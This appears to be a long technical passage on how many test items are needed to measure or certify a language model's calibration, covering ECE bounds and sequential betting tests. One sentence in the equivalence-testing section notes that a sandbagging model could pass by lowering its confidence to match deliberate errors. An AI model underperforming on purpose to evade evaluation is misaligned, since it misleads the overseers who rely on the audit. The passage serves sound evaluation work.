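A small ECE does not by itself show that a model is calibrated. Lee and colleagues adjusted the confidence of several image classifiers and tested them on 8,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. T-Cal rejected a version of ResNet 50 with an ECE of 0.62% as miscalibrated, but a version of VGG-19 adjusted by the same method passed with an ECE of 1.13%. On CIFAR-100, a version of ResNet 56 with an ECE of 1.84% passed while another with 1.57% failed, although the two versions were given different tests because the second used only a limited set of confidence values. The tables mark a pass as "accept", but Lee and colleagues warn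 that this means only that the test found no significant evidence of miscalibration.

### Estimating the error takes more items than detecting it

A test for miscalibration has to distinguish zero error from an error above some size. An estimate has to say how large the error is, which is harder. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate ECE from m items with known answers. In the worst case, the typical error of the best possible estimate is of the order of:

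(L × error rate / m)^(1/3)

L limits how fast the calibration gap can change with confidence. If L is 1, a ten-point change in confidence can change the gap by at most ten points. The error rate is the share of answers the model gets wrong.

The cube root comes from choosing the bin width to balance two errors. With B bins, the gap can vary by up to L/B inside a bin, and the noise is about √(error rate × B / m), so adding bins reduces the first error but increases the second. The two are equal when B is (L² × m / error rate)^(1/3), which gives a total error of the order in the formula. Wang also proves that no other method has a substantially better worst case, up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of m.

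With 200 items, an error rate of 20% and L equal to 1, the formula gives (0.2/200)^(1/3) = 0.10, and the best number of bins is ten. In the worst case, an evaluator can therefore expect to know the ECE only to within about ten percentage points. The formula has no stated constant, so the true limit could be several points higher or lower. Halving the formula's value requires eight times as many items, so reaching 0.05 takes 1,600 items and reaching 0.02 takes 25,000.

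Wang argues that better models are harder to audit. The smallest calibration error an audit can detect shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, but more slowly than the error rate. With 200 items, it is half the error rate for a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and more than twice the error rate for one that is wrong 2% of the time. A model's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate, so a model that is right 98% of the time can be at most two points overconfident on average. Detecting a calibration error as large as the error rate takes a number of items equal to at least about 1 divided by the error rate, or 50 for this model, because with fewer the evaluator would expect to see less than one wrong answer.

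The lower bound assumes that a good share of the model's confidences lie near its actual accuracy. It is also a worst case over all the ways the gap could vary. If the evaluator can assume the gap has a simple form, such as a single parameter that makes all confidences too high or too low, the error shrinks like 1/√m instead.

According to Wang, the evaluator can also do better by choosing which items to check. The model states its confidence on a large pool of questions, and the evaluator obtains correct answers only at selected confidence levels. For this method, Wang gives a limit of the order of √(error rate / m), which does not depend on L and is about 0.03 in the 200-item example.

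The proof of this second result wrongly assumes that, because there is a limit on how fast the calibration gap can change, the gap can be near zero only over a narrow range of confidence. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies that limit with a gap of zero everywhere. The faster rate may hold for models with large errors that mostly go one way, but Wang has not proved it for models that are nearly calibrated. In tests with three language models, choosing the items made the estimates converge about 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, close to the predicted 1.5, but all three models were badly overconfident.

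### Measurements on language models

Wang tested those three models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and used the probability each model gave its chosen option as its confidence. Llama-3.1-405B had an error rate of 16% and an ECE of 0.118, with a 95% interval of 0.113 to 0.124. Wang's formula gives a limit of 0.025, about four times the corresponding limit for accuracy. The ECE was 0.143 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 0.262 for Llama-4-Maverick. All three are open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best current ones.

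The table shows results for Qwen3-Next-80B on five benchmarks of different sizes. The noise column is the average ECE that a calibrated model with the same accuracy would get, using ten equal bins.

| Benchmark | Items | Error rate | Measured ECE | Noise alone | Wang's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| HellaSwag | 9,447 | 0.097 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
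| WinoGrande | 1,198 | 0.208 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.038 | 0.104 |

The measured ECE follows the error rate far more closely than it follows the number of items. The model is almost certain of nearly every answer, so its ECE is close to the share of answers it gets wrong. On MMLU, its average confidence is 98%, and 86% of its answers have confidence above 99%.

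This also means that Wang's limit is too pessimistic for these models. Llama-3.1-405B has an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 84%, and the 12-point difference is its ECE. Because this is a difference between two averages, an evaluator with 200 items could estimate it to within about five points, where the formula suggests ten. An exact test of 96% against 84% needs only about 34 items to detect it. The assumption behind the lower bound also fits poorly, since few of the model's confidences are near 84%.

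The limit also depends on L, which is hard to estimate. For Qwen3-Next-80B on MMLU, Wang estimates L as 2.45 and 5, which give limits of 0.031 and 0.039.

To isolate the effect of sample size, Wang built an artificial classifier with 20,000 items and a known ECE, then estimated the ECE from random subsets of 50 to 10,000 items, 200 times at each size. The spread of the estimates shrank in line with the formula across the whole range.

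Sample size matters more when evaluators use ECE to rank models. Sabir and colleagues tested six open models on sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person identified by occupation, and counted a model as right if it agreed with human annotators about which pronoun was stereotypical. On Winogender, which has 720 sentences, the ECE was 0.086 for GPT-J-6B, 0.099 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.373 for Gemma-2-9B. With ten equal bins, noise alone would contribute about 0.04. Gemma's ECE is far above that, but the difference between the other two is too small to rank them without a further test.

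### Distance to calibration

ECE needs so many items partly because it counts errors that hardly matter in practice. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on half the items and 61% on the other half. It is right on 70% of the first half and 51% of the second, so its ECE is 0.10. But if it moved each stated confidence by half a point, to 60.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because its overall accuracy is 60.5%.

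Hu and colleagues use a measure that reflects this, the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change in the stated confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For the model above, it is at most 0.005. If a model always states the same confidence, the distance equals the ordinary gap between confidence and accuracy.

An evaluator can approximate the distance to calibration to within a constant factor by calculating the smooth calibration error, which needs no bins. Each answer gets a weight between −1 and 1, and answers with similar confidence must have similar weights. The evaluator chooses the weights that maximise the weighted average of the gaps between confidence and correctness. Opposite errors at neighbouring confidences cancel because their weights are almost equal, while a consistent error over a wider range remains.

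Hu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² items are necessary and sufficient to distinguish a calibrated model from one that is at least ε away from calibration. They require the test to be right two times in three, but the order of magnitude also holds for the stricter standard used here. For a distance of 0.10, the formula gives 100 items, and the exact binomial test needs 116 to distinguish 80% from 70%.

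For several measures related to ECE, a test provably needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 items. The proof uses a model with many closely spaced confidence levels, each off by the same amount in a random direction. Because these errors follow no overall trend, an ECE-type test has to detect the error at each level from a few answers. The model's distance to calibration is small, so a test for that distance is allowed to pass it.

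The table compares how fast the number of items grows as an evaluator looks for smaller errors.

| Task | Multiplier to halve the error | Multiplier from ten points to two |
|---|---|---|
| Test a single confidence level | 4 | 25 |
| Test distance to calibration | 4 | 25 |
| Test ECE, if the gap changes gradually | 5.7 | 56 |
| Estimate ECE, if the gap changes gradually | 8 | 125 |
| Test ECE, if the gap is only continuous | no number is enough | no number is enough |

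The better measure depends on how people will use the confidences. Someone who treats 60% and 61% alike loses little from the errors that the distance ignores, but someone who might respond to them completely differently could lose more. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, study how much a decision-maker could gain by reinterpreting a model's stated confidences. If any reinterpretation is allowed, the possible gain is closely tied to ECE, and no finite sample is enough to estimate it without further assumptions. A finite sample is enough if the reinterpretation can never assign a lower probability to a higher stated confidence. Most practical rules, such as "act if the model is at least 80% sure", respect that order, so a measure that is feasible to test is usually enough for the user's needs.

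### Showing that a model is calibrated

To show that a model is calibrated, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the calibration error is at least as large as a chosen margin.

Suppose the stated confidence is 90% and the margin is five points. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one of the null hypothesis that accuracy is 85% or lower and one of the null hypothesis that it is 95% or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim that the model is calibrated to within five points. The combined false-alarm rate is at most 5%, because accuracy cannot be below 85% and above 95% at once. Equivalently, the evaluator can check that a 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely between 85% and 95%.

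If the model is perfectly calibrated, the number of items for 80% power is approximately:

n = p(1−p) × (z_α + z_(β/2))² / margin²

As before, z_α is 1.645. A calibrated model can fail by scoring too low or too high, so the 20% chance of failure splits into 10% on each side, and z_(β/2) is 1.282. At a stated confidence of 90%, a margin of five points requires 0.09 × 8.56 / 0.0025, or about 308 items. A margin of two points requires about 1,930.

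| Stated confidence | Ten-point margin | Five-point margin | Two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 206 | 822 | 5,140 |
| 80% | 137 | 548 | 3,430 |
| 90% | 83 (overconfidence only) | 308 | 1,930 |

At 90%, a ten-point margin reaches 100%, so the evaluator only has to rule out overconfidence.

These figures are slightly too low for an exact test. With 308 items, an exact binomial test passes a model that makes between 23 and 35 errors, and a calibrated model falls in that range about 76% of the time. A few dozen more items raise the power to 80%.

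The assumption of perfect calibration makes a bigger difference. If the model states 90% confidence but is right 88% of the time, it is only three points inside the edge of the five-point margin, and showing that it is within the margin takes roughly 820 items. An evaluator who expects a small error should either plan for the larger number or choose a wider margin before seeing any answers, since widening it afterwards until the model passes invalidates the test.

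Each confidence level needs its own items. For a model that uses 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, testing whether accuracy is within five percentage points of stated confidence at each level requires about 3,250 items in total. But a perfectly calibrated model would then pass all five tests only about a third of the time, because it has an 80% chance of passing each one. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% takes about 5,100 items. The evaluator does not need a stricter false-alarm rate at each level, because the model has to pass every test before the evaluator makes the overall claim.

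An equivalence test comparing average confidence with average accuracy needs far fewer items, but it would pass the model that was ten points off in opposite directions at 60% and 90%. Requiring a pass at every confidence level rules out such errors, though a sandbagging model could still pass by lowering its confidence to match its deliberate errors.

Hu and colleagues' "tolerant" test covers the whole range at once. It distinguishes models whose distance to calibration is below one threshold from those above a higher one. The number of items needed grows with 1 divided by the square of the difference between the thresholds, so separating models within two points of calibration from those at least seven points away would take on the order of 400 items, up to a constant they do not specify. Their basic guarantee allows a wrong verdict one time in three, so to match the standard of an equivalence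 test, the evaluator would also have to limit the chance of passing a poorly calibrated model to 5%.

If a model states 90% confidence on all 200 items, an evaluator can establish that its accuracy is within about six points of 90%. The margin is about eight points at 80% confidence and about ten at 60%. If the 200 items are spread evenly over five confidence levels, each level has only 40 items, and the margin at 80% grows to about 19 points.

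## Tests that can stop at any time

A fixed-length test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the evaluator chooses the number of items in advance and doesn't act on the results until the end. Many people instead check the results as they arrive and stop once the p-value drops below 5%. Each look gives a calibrated model another chance to fail by chance. For a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data, five equally spaced looks raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%.

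Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a treatment with no effect and checked each trial 100 times. In 37.6% of the trials, at least one check gave a p-value below 5%. If the checks continue forever, the rate reaches 100%, because random variation eventually carries the score past any fixed number of standard errors. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that the statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

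The same thing happens in the running example, where a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If the evaluator recalculates the exact one-sided p-value after each item, two errors in the first three items are enough to reject calibration. A calibrated model fails this test 5.4% of the time within eight items and about 13% of the time within 50.

Clinical trials handle this by planning a few looks at the data in advance and using a stricter cut-off at each. In Patra and Jha's example, the p-value must be below about 0.005 at a look halfway through, or below about 0.048 at the end. The method works only if the looks follow the plan. An evaluator who wants to stop at any item, for any reason, needs a different measure of evidence.

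### Betting against the null hypothesis

A hypothetical bettor starts with one unit of money and suspects that the model is overconfident. If the model is calibrated, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the fair odds on an error are 9 to 1. Before each item, the bettor stakes a ninth of their money on an error. They keep 8/9 (about 0.89) of their money if the answer is right and double it if the answer is wrong, because a winning bet pays nine times the stake.

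If the model is calibrated, the bettor's money changes by an average factor of 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the bettor expects no gain or loss. If the model is right only 80% of the time, the average factor is 1.11. A large gain is therefore evidence that the odds were wrong.

The bettor's return on one unit is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The running total is an e-process. Its expected value under the null is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. Ramdas and colleagues trace the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 work and credit much of its recent form to Shafer, who calls the return a "betting score".

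The stake of one ninth comes from the alternative hypothesis that accuracy is 80%. With this stake, each factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at 80% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%. The factor is 0.8/0.9 for a right answer and 0.2/0.1 for an error. If the real accuracy is 80%, no other bet gives a higher expected logarithm of wealth.

The logarithm matters because wealth multiplies from item to item. A bettor who maximized only expected wealth would bet everything on the next answer being wrong. With a 20% error rate, that bet returns 2 units on average, which is more than 1.11, but a single right answer reduces the bettor's wealth to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen call choosing the bet with the highest expected log wealth "growth-rate optimality".

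The same bet also tests the broader null that the model is right at least 90% of the time. At 95% accuracy, for example, the average factor is 0.94, so the bettor loses money on average.

### Ville's inequality

Ville proved that if the null is true, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the evaluator can therefore reject the null as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however often they have checked it.

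To prove this, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, or after N items if that has not happened. Each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Wealth never falls below zero, and every run that reaches 20 ends with at least 20. The expected final wealth is therefore at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability cannot exceed 1/20. This is true for every N, so the bound also applies to a test with no limit on the number of items.

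The rejection stands even if wealth later falls below 20, because the inequality covers the highest wealth ever reached. One divided by that peak is a p-value that stays valid however often the results are checked. For example, a peak of 8 gives a p-value of 12.5%.

The real false-alarm rate is usually below 5%. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process checked 100 times gave a false alarm in 2.2% of trials. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) show that when the bets are fair, the whole gap comes from runs that jump past 20 instead of landing on it and runs that end with money left but never reach 20.

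An evaluator who commits to a maximum length can use a lower threshold. In a test of 50% against 60% accuracy with at most 150 items, de la Peña and colleagues found that the threshold of 20 gives a false-alarm rate of 2.9% and a power of 64%. A threshold of 13.15 keeps the false-alarm rate just under 5% and raises the power to 71%. The lower threshold no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate under 5% if the evaluator continues past item 150.

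### The running example, item by item

The table follows the bettor's wealth over ten answers, three of them wrong.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Wealth | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 4.44 | 3.95 | 3.51 |

A wealth of 3.51 is weak evidence of overconfidence. The evaluator can stop here without rejecting, or continue from 3.51 with more items. One error cancels out nearly six right answers, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the final wealth. Five errors in a row from the start would raise the wealth to 32 and end the test, but four would raise it only to 16, and the test would continue.

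After n items with k errors, the wealth is 2^k × (8/9)^(n−k). The number of errors needed to reject after n items is the smallest k that makes the wealth at least 20.

| Items so far | Errors needed to reject | Average errors at 90% accuracy | Average errors at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 19 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 | 33 | 20 | 40 |

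At 50 items, the fixed-length test needs 10 errors and the e-process needs 11. The extra error is part of the trade-off for being able to stop at other numbers of items.

If the model is right 80% of the time, each item adds on average 0.8 × ln(0.889) + 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.0444 to the natural logarithm of the wealth. The wealth has to grow from 1 to 20, so its logarithm has to grow by ln(20), or 3.00. The expected length of the test is therefore 3.00 / 0.0444, or about 68 items, close to the 69 that the quick formula gives for a fixed-length test.

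This calculation assumes that the wealth lands exactly on 20. But the test always ends on an error, which doubles a wealth between 10 and 20 to one between 20 and 40. The log of the final wealth therefore exceeds ln(20) by at most ln(2), or 0.69 nats, so the true average lies between 68 and 83 items. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove that in general the expected stopping time is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth per item, plus a correction that shrinks relative to the total as the threshold rises.

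Individual runs also vary widely around the average. If a model happens to answer its first 20 items correctly, the bettor is left with 0.09 and has to build up from there. With no limit on length, the test would still eventually reject an 80%-accurate model with probability 1.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, recover what the test wastes when the wealth jumps past the threshold. Suppose the wealth is 12. An error would take it to 24, but 20 is enough to reject. If the bettor gives up the surplus 4, a right answer can multiply the wealth by 0.926 instead of 0.889, and the average factor for a calibrated model is still 1. The adjusted test never stops later than the original and sometimes stops sooner.

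The evaluator may also run out of items before the wealth reaches 20. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows that the evaluator can then draw a random number between 0 and 1 and reject if the wealth is at least 20 times that number. A final wealth of 10, for example, leads to rejection half the time. The 5% guarantee still holds, but few developers would want a safety verdict to depend on a random draw.

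### Wald's test and its second boundary

The e-process above can reject calibration but never accept it. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses the same likelihood ratio but adds a second boundary below 1. The evaluator rejects the null if the ratio reaches the upper boundary, accepts it if the ratio falls to the lower one, and otherwise asks another question.

Wald's approximate boundaries are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the false-alarm rate and β is the probability of missing the alternative when it is true. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, β is 20% and the boundaries are 16 and 0.21. In the running example, four errors in a row reach the upper boundary, and 14 right answers in a row reach the lower one.

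These boundaries are exact only if the ratio never jumps past them. Fischer and Ramdas note that otherwise the boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to at most α + β, which is 25% here. The false-alarm rate alone could be as high as 6.25%. Boundaries of 1/α and β, or 20 and 0.2, keep both rates within their limits but usually make the test somewhat longer.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer items on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the null or the alternative is true. The result applies to the test's actual error rates, which are hard to calculate, so a test with approximate boundaries is not the most efficient one for its intended rates. The result also covers only the two accuracies used in the ratio. If the true accuracy is about 85.5%, the logarithm of the ratio does not rise or fall on average,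 and the test can take much longer.

Accepting the null in Wald's test is a weak form of the equivalence claim, because with a lower boundary of 0.2, a model that is right only 80% of the time may still be accepted up to 20% of the time. To claim at the 5% level that accuracy is above 80%, the evaluator has to reverse the bet, so that a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and an error halves it. The null is now "accuracy is 80% or lower", and the threshold is again 20. If the model is right 90% of the time, the log of the wealth grows by an average of 0.037 nats per item and reaches the threshold after about 82 items, ignoring overshoot. A model that made no errors would need 26 items.

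### Betting when the real accuracy is unknown

All these bets assume that an overconfident model is right exactly 80% of the time. If that guess is wrong, the false-alarm rate doesn't change, but the test's power can be greatly reduced. If the real accuracy is 85%, the bet on 80% gains only 0.004 nats per item and needs about 777 items on average to reach a wealth of 20. Above 85.5%, the expected logarithm of the wealth falls with each item even though the model is overconfident, so the wealth tends to shrink over a long test and may never reach 20.

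A mixture reduces this risk. The evaluator divides the starting money among several bettors, each with a different alternative, and uses their combined wealth. The total is still an e-process, because averaging quantities with expected values of at most 1 gives another such quantity. Vovk and Wang showed that averaging e-values is valid even when they depend on one another. The table gives the expected number of items before overshoot for two single bets and an equal mixture of them.

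| Real accuracy | Bet on 80% | Bet on 85% | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 777 | 245 | at most 302 |
| 80% | 68 | 85 | at most 84 |
| 70% | 24 | 37 | at most 30 |

The mixture has at least half the wealth the better bettor would have had alone, so hedging reduces log wealth by at most ln(2), or 0.69 nats. Making up a loss of that size takes about 16 more items if the real accuracy is 80%, and about 57 more if it is 85%.

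Another approach is to learn the alternative during the test. Before each item, the evaluator estimates the error rate from the earlier answers and bets as if the estimate were true. The estimate must never be exactly 0% or 100%, since that would stake everything on one result. A simple choice is (errors so far + 1) / (items so far + 2). With this rule, the plug-in bets give the same wealth as a mixture spread evenly over every possible accuracy, and the total has a compact form:

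wealth = 1 / [(n + 1) × probability of exactly k errors in n items if the null is true]

This version detects underconfidence as well as overconfidence. In the running example, it needs 13 errors in 50 items to reject, two more than the bet on 80%, because it places some of its bets on accuracies far from the real one. To test only for overconfidence, the evaluator has to restrict the alternatives to accuracies below 90%.

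The stated confidence can also vary from item to item. The factor for a right answer is then the accuracy the bettor expects divided by the confidence stated for that item, and the factor for an error is the error rate the bettor expects divided by the error rate implied by that confidence. These bets also work on the earlier model whose miscalibration cancels out in a pooled test (right 70% of the time when it says 60%, and 80% of the time when it says 90%). A bettor who bets on right answers at 60% and on errors at 90% gains 0.033 nats per item on average, and reaches 20 after about 91 items. If the evaluator doesn't know the direction of the miscalibration at each confidence level, they can learn it, but this takes extra items.

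Bets can also handle partial credit, or the average of several attempts at an item. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, cover any score between 0 and 1. If the null says that the mean score is m, each score X multiplies the wealth by:

1 + λ × (X − m)

The evaluator chooses λ before seeing X. A positive λ is a bet that the mean is above m, and a negative λ is a bet that it is below. Keeping λ between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m prevents the wealth from going negative. The bet of one ninth corresponds to a λ of −10/9. If a model gets three of four attempts right on an item, its score is 0.75, which is 0.15 below m, and the factor is 1 + 10/9 × 0.15, or about 1.17.

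Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every fair betting strategy against this null has this form, so the evaluator need not consider others. They recommend betting more when the scores so far have varied little, which helps most with models that score about the same on every item. They also advise splitting the money between an upward and a downward bet when the direction is unknown. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses e-processes to choose settings for trained models, such as confidence thresholds, with fewer labelled examples.

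### From tests to confidence sequences

A confidence interval contains the accuracies that a test does not reject, and the same construction works for tests that can stop at any time. The evaluator runs a separate betting game against each possible accuracy and keeps the accuracies for which the bettor's wealth is still below 20. Ville's inequality gives the bettor at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in the game against the true accuracy. The intervals produced after each item form a confidence sequence, and with probability at least 95%, all of them contain the true accuracy.

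With the compact formula above, an accuracy p stays in the interval after n items if the observed score has a probability above 1 / (20 × (n + 1)) at that accuracy. For 30 right answers out of 50, the interval runs from 38% to 79%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid only if the test length is chosen in advance, runs from 45% to 74%. For 300 right answers out of 500, the formula gives 52% to 67%, and a Wilson interval gives 56% to 64%.

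The extra width lets an evaluator add items until the interval is narrow enough for the claim. To show that a model with 90% confidence is calibrated to within five points, the evaluator can continue until the whole interval lies between 85% and 95%. Stopping at the first ordinary interval that fits would produce false claims of calibration more often than the stated rate. The evaluator can also keep only the overlap of all the intervals so far, because an accuracy that one interval excludes stays excluded.

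### What the guarantee still requires

The evaluator has to fix each bet before seeing whether the answer is right. The bet can depend on the question, the model's stated confidence and all earlier results. Choosing the alternative that best fits the finished data breaks this rule. If the first two answers are wrong, the best-fitting error rate is 100%, which would multiply the wealth by 100 instead of 4. Dropping a question as faulty after seeing that the model got it right also breaks the rule, because it cancels a losing bet. Abandoning a test whose wealth has fallen and reporting only a new one, started from 1 on fresh items, breaks it too.

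The null hypothesis also has to limit the chance of an error given everything seen so far, not just the average error rate over the whole test. Suppose a reading test has five questions on each passage, and the model gets either all five right or all five wrong. If it understands 90% of passages, it is right 90% of the time overall. But one time in ten it misunderstands the first passage and makes five errors in a row, which takes the bettor to 32, so the false-alarm rate is already 10% after one passage. Treating each passage as a single item with a score between 0 and 1 solves the problem, provided the passages are independent draws.

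The order of the questions can cause the same failure. If a model is right on 99% of the easy half of a benchmark and 81% of the hard half, its overall accuracy is 90%. If the easy questions come first, a bettor who learns from recent answers can make money on the hard half, even though the claim about the overall average is true. The same can happen if the evaluator moves to harder questions after seeing early results. Random order avoids this, although in a finite benchmark the odds still have to change as questions run out. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model would get 180 of 200 questions right. If it has 85 right after 100, it must get 95 of the remaining 100, so the fair odds on the next question are based on 95% accuracy, not 90%.

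The items need not be equally hard or fully independent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the guarantee holds even if an adversary sees the earlier results and the next bet before choosing the next score's distribution, as long as the mean of that distribution matches the null. If each answer has at least a 90% chance of being right given everything that came before, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, even if the model changes its behaviour in response to the test.

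## Fixed and sequential tests on the same problem

In the running example, a model states 90% confidence in every answer, and the evaluator suspects that it is right only 80% of the time. Wald's test decides between the two rates with 40% to 50% fewer items, on average, than a fixed-length test with about the same error rates. The one-sided e-process saves few items at 80% power and is not guaranteed to stop, but it will eventually detect the overconfidence if the evaluator doesn't run out of items.

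### Average length

The fixed test takes 69 items by the quick formula and 78 by the exact calculation. Wald's test ends at one of two boundaries, 16 or 0.21, whose natural logarithms are 2.77 and −1.56. If the model is right 80% of the time, the test should end at the upper boundary in 80% of runs and at the lower one in 20%, so the average logarithm at the end is 1.91. Each item adds 0.0444 on average, so the test takes an average of about 43 items (1.91 / 0.0444). If the model is right 90% of the time, the average logarithm at the end is −1.34 and each item subtracts 0.0367 on average, so the test takes an average of about 37 items.

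This is Wald's approximation, which ignores overshoot. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for the detection of a single electron spin* notes that this approximation slightly understates the average. For the running example, an exact calculation gives averages of about 48 and 39 items. Overshoot also raises the e-process's average from 68 items to about 73.

| Test | Average items, accuracy 80% | Average items, accuracy 90% | Chance of rejecting at 80% | False-alarm rate |
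|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 78 | 78 | 81% | 4.5% |
| Fixed length, stopped once the verdict is certain | 62 | 73 | 81% | 4.5% |
| Wald's test | 48 | 39 | 81% | 4% |
| One-sided e-process | 73 | usually never stops | 100% in the end | 4% |

The test in the second row can use fewer items without changing the result. The evaluator can stop at the 13th error or at the 66th right answer, because 13 errors are no longer possible after 66 right answers.

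Wald's test saves a larger share of observations when the error rates are smaller. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) compares it with a fixed test on normally distributed data, with both error rates equal. The average saving is about 51% when both rates are 5% and 58% when both are 1%, and it approaches 75% as they shrink towards zero. An evaluator can also use the saving to make the test stricter. Pramanik, Johnson and Bhattacharya (2018), in *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, found that sequential tests with a 0.5% false-alarm rate need about as many observations on average as fixed tests with a 5% rate.

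The e-process also looks better at higher power. A fixed test needs 109 items for 90% power and about 133 for 95%, while the e-process still averages 73. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed test with 95% power needed 2,676 observations, while the sequential test stopped after 1,806 on average. But when the sequential test was applied only once, at observation 2,676, its power was 73%. Its advantage comes entirely from being able to stop whenever the evidence is strong enough, so an evaluator who looks only at the end loses that advantage.

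The number of items needed also varies widely around the average. If the model is right 80% of the time, half of all e-process runs end by item 55, but nearly a quarter continue past item 100.

### When the suspected accuracy is wrong

All three tests were built to detect an accuracy of 80%. If the model is right 70% of the time, Wald's test needs about 21 items on average and the e-process about 24. The fixed test would almost certainly reject too, but it needs about 43 items even if the evaluator stops at the 13th error.

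If the real accuracy is 85%, every test does badly. The fixed test still uses 78 items and misses the overconfidence about 61% of the time. Wald's test averages about 53 items by the approximate formula and accepts the model in about 59% of runs. The e-process never accepts the model, but it needs 777 items on average.

The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to find the test with the shortest average length at whichever accuracy makes that test take longest. For Wald's test, this accuracy lies between the two being compared. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) solves the problem numerically for right-or-wrong data, and its method for calculating exact error rates and average lengths probably works for any sequential test with a maximum length.

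Another remedy is to spread the bets over many possible accuracies. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) studies a test of this kind, with a maximum length, for online experiments. When the effect size is uncertain and samples are very large, the test can approach the power of the best fixed test while using fewer observations on average. It stops early if the effect is large, whereas a fixed test must be long enough to detect the smallest effect that matters.

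### When the items run out

A sequential test limited to 50 or 100 items may end without a decision. The table shows results for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Test | Rejected by item 50 | Undecided at 50 | Rejected by item 100 | Undecided at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 56% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Wald's test | 50% | 36% | 74% | 8% |
| One-sided e-process | 47% | 53% | 77% | 23% |

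The fixed-length figures come from separate tests designed for 50 and 100 items. In the remaining runs, the fixed test fails to reject, and Wald's test wrongly accepts the model as calibrated in 15% of runs by item 50 and 18% by item 100. If the model is calibrated, Wald's test accepts it in 75% of runs by item 50 and 91% by item 100.

*Always Valid Inference* treats a run that reaches the maximum length as inconclusive. This keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit, but evaluators should not report an inconclusive run as a pass. Doing so would pass the overconfident model in more than half of all 50-item e-process runs.

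An evaluator who knows the size of the pool in advance can use a better sequential test. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any fixed-length test can be converted into one that is valid at every item and gives the same verdict at the last item. After each answer, the evaluator calculates the probability that the fixed-length test will reject if the remaining answers come from a calibrated model. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, turn this into a stopping rule by rejecting as soon as that probability is high enough.

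In the running example, the 50-item test rejects at ten errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2.45%. After each item, the evaluator can compute the probability that a calibrated model would reach ten errors by the end of the test, given the results so far. If the model is calibrated, this probability starts at 2.45% and stays there on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 49% (2.45% divided by 0.05) is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and reject when it reaches 49%. For example, if the model has made eight errors in 30 items, the probability that a calibrated model would make at least two more in the last 20 is 61%, which is above 49%, so the evaluator can stop and reject.

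This rule detects the overconfident model within 50 items 60% of the time, compared with 56% for the fixed test and 47% for the e-process. It beats the fixed test because whole-number cut-offs limited that test to half of its allowed false-alarm rate. However, the rule is designed for 50 items, so the evaluator cannot simply continue if more become available later.

### Drawing from a finite pool

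Evaluators usually draw questions from a benchmark without repeating any. This can change the number of items needed, depending on what the claim is about.

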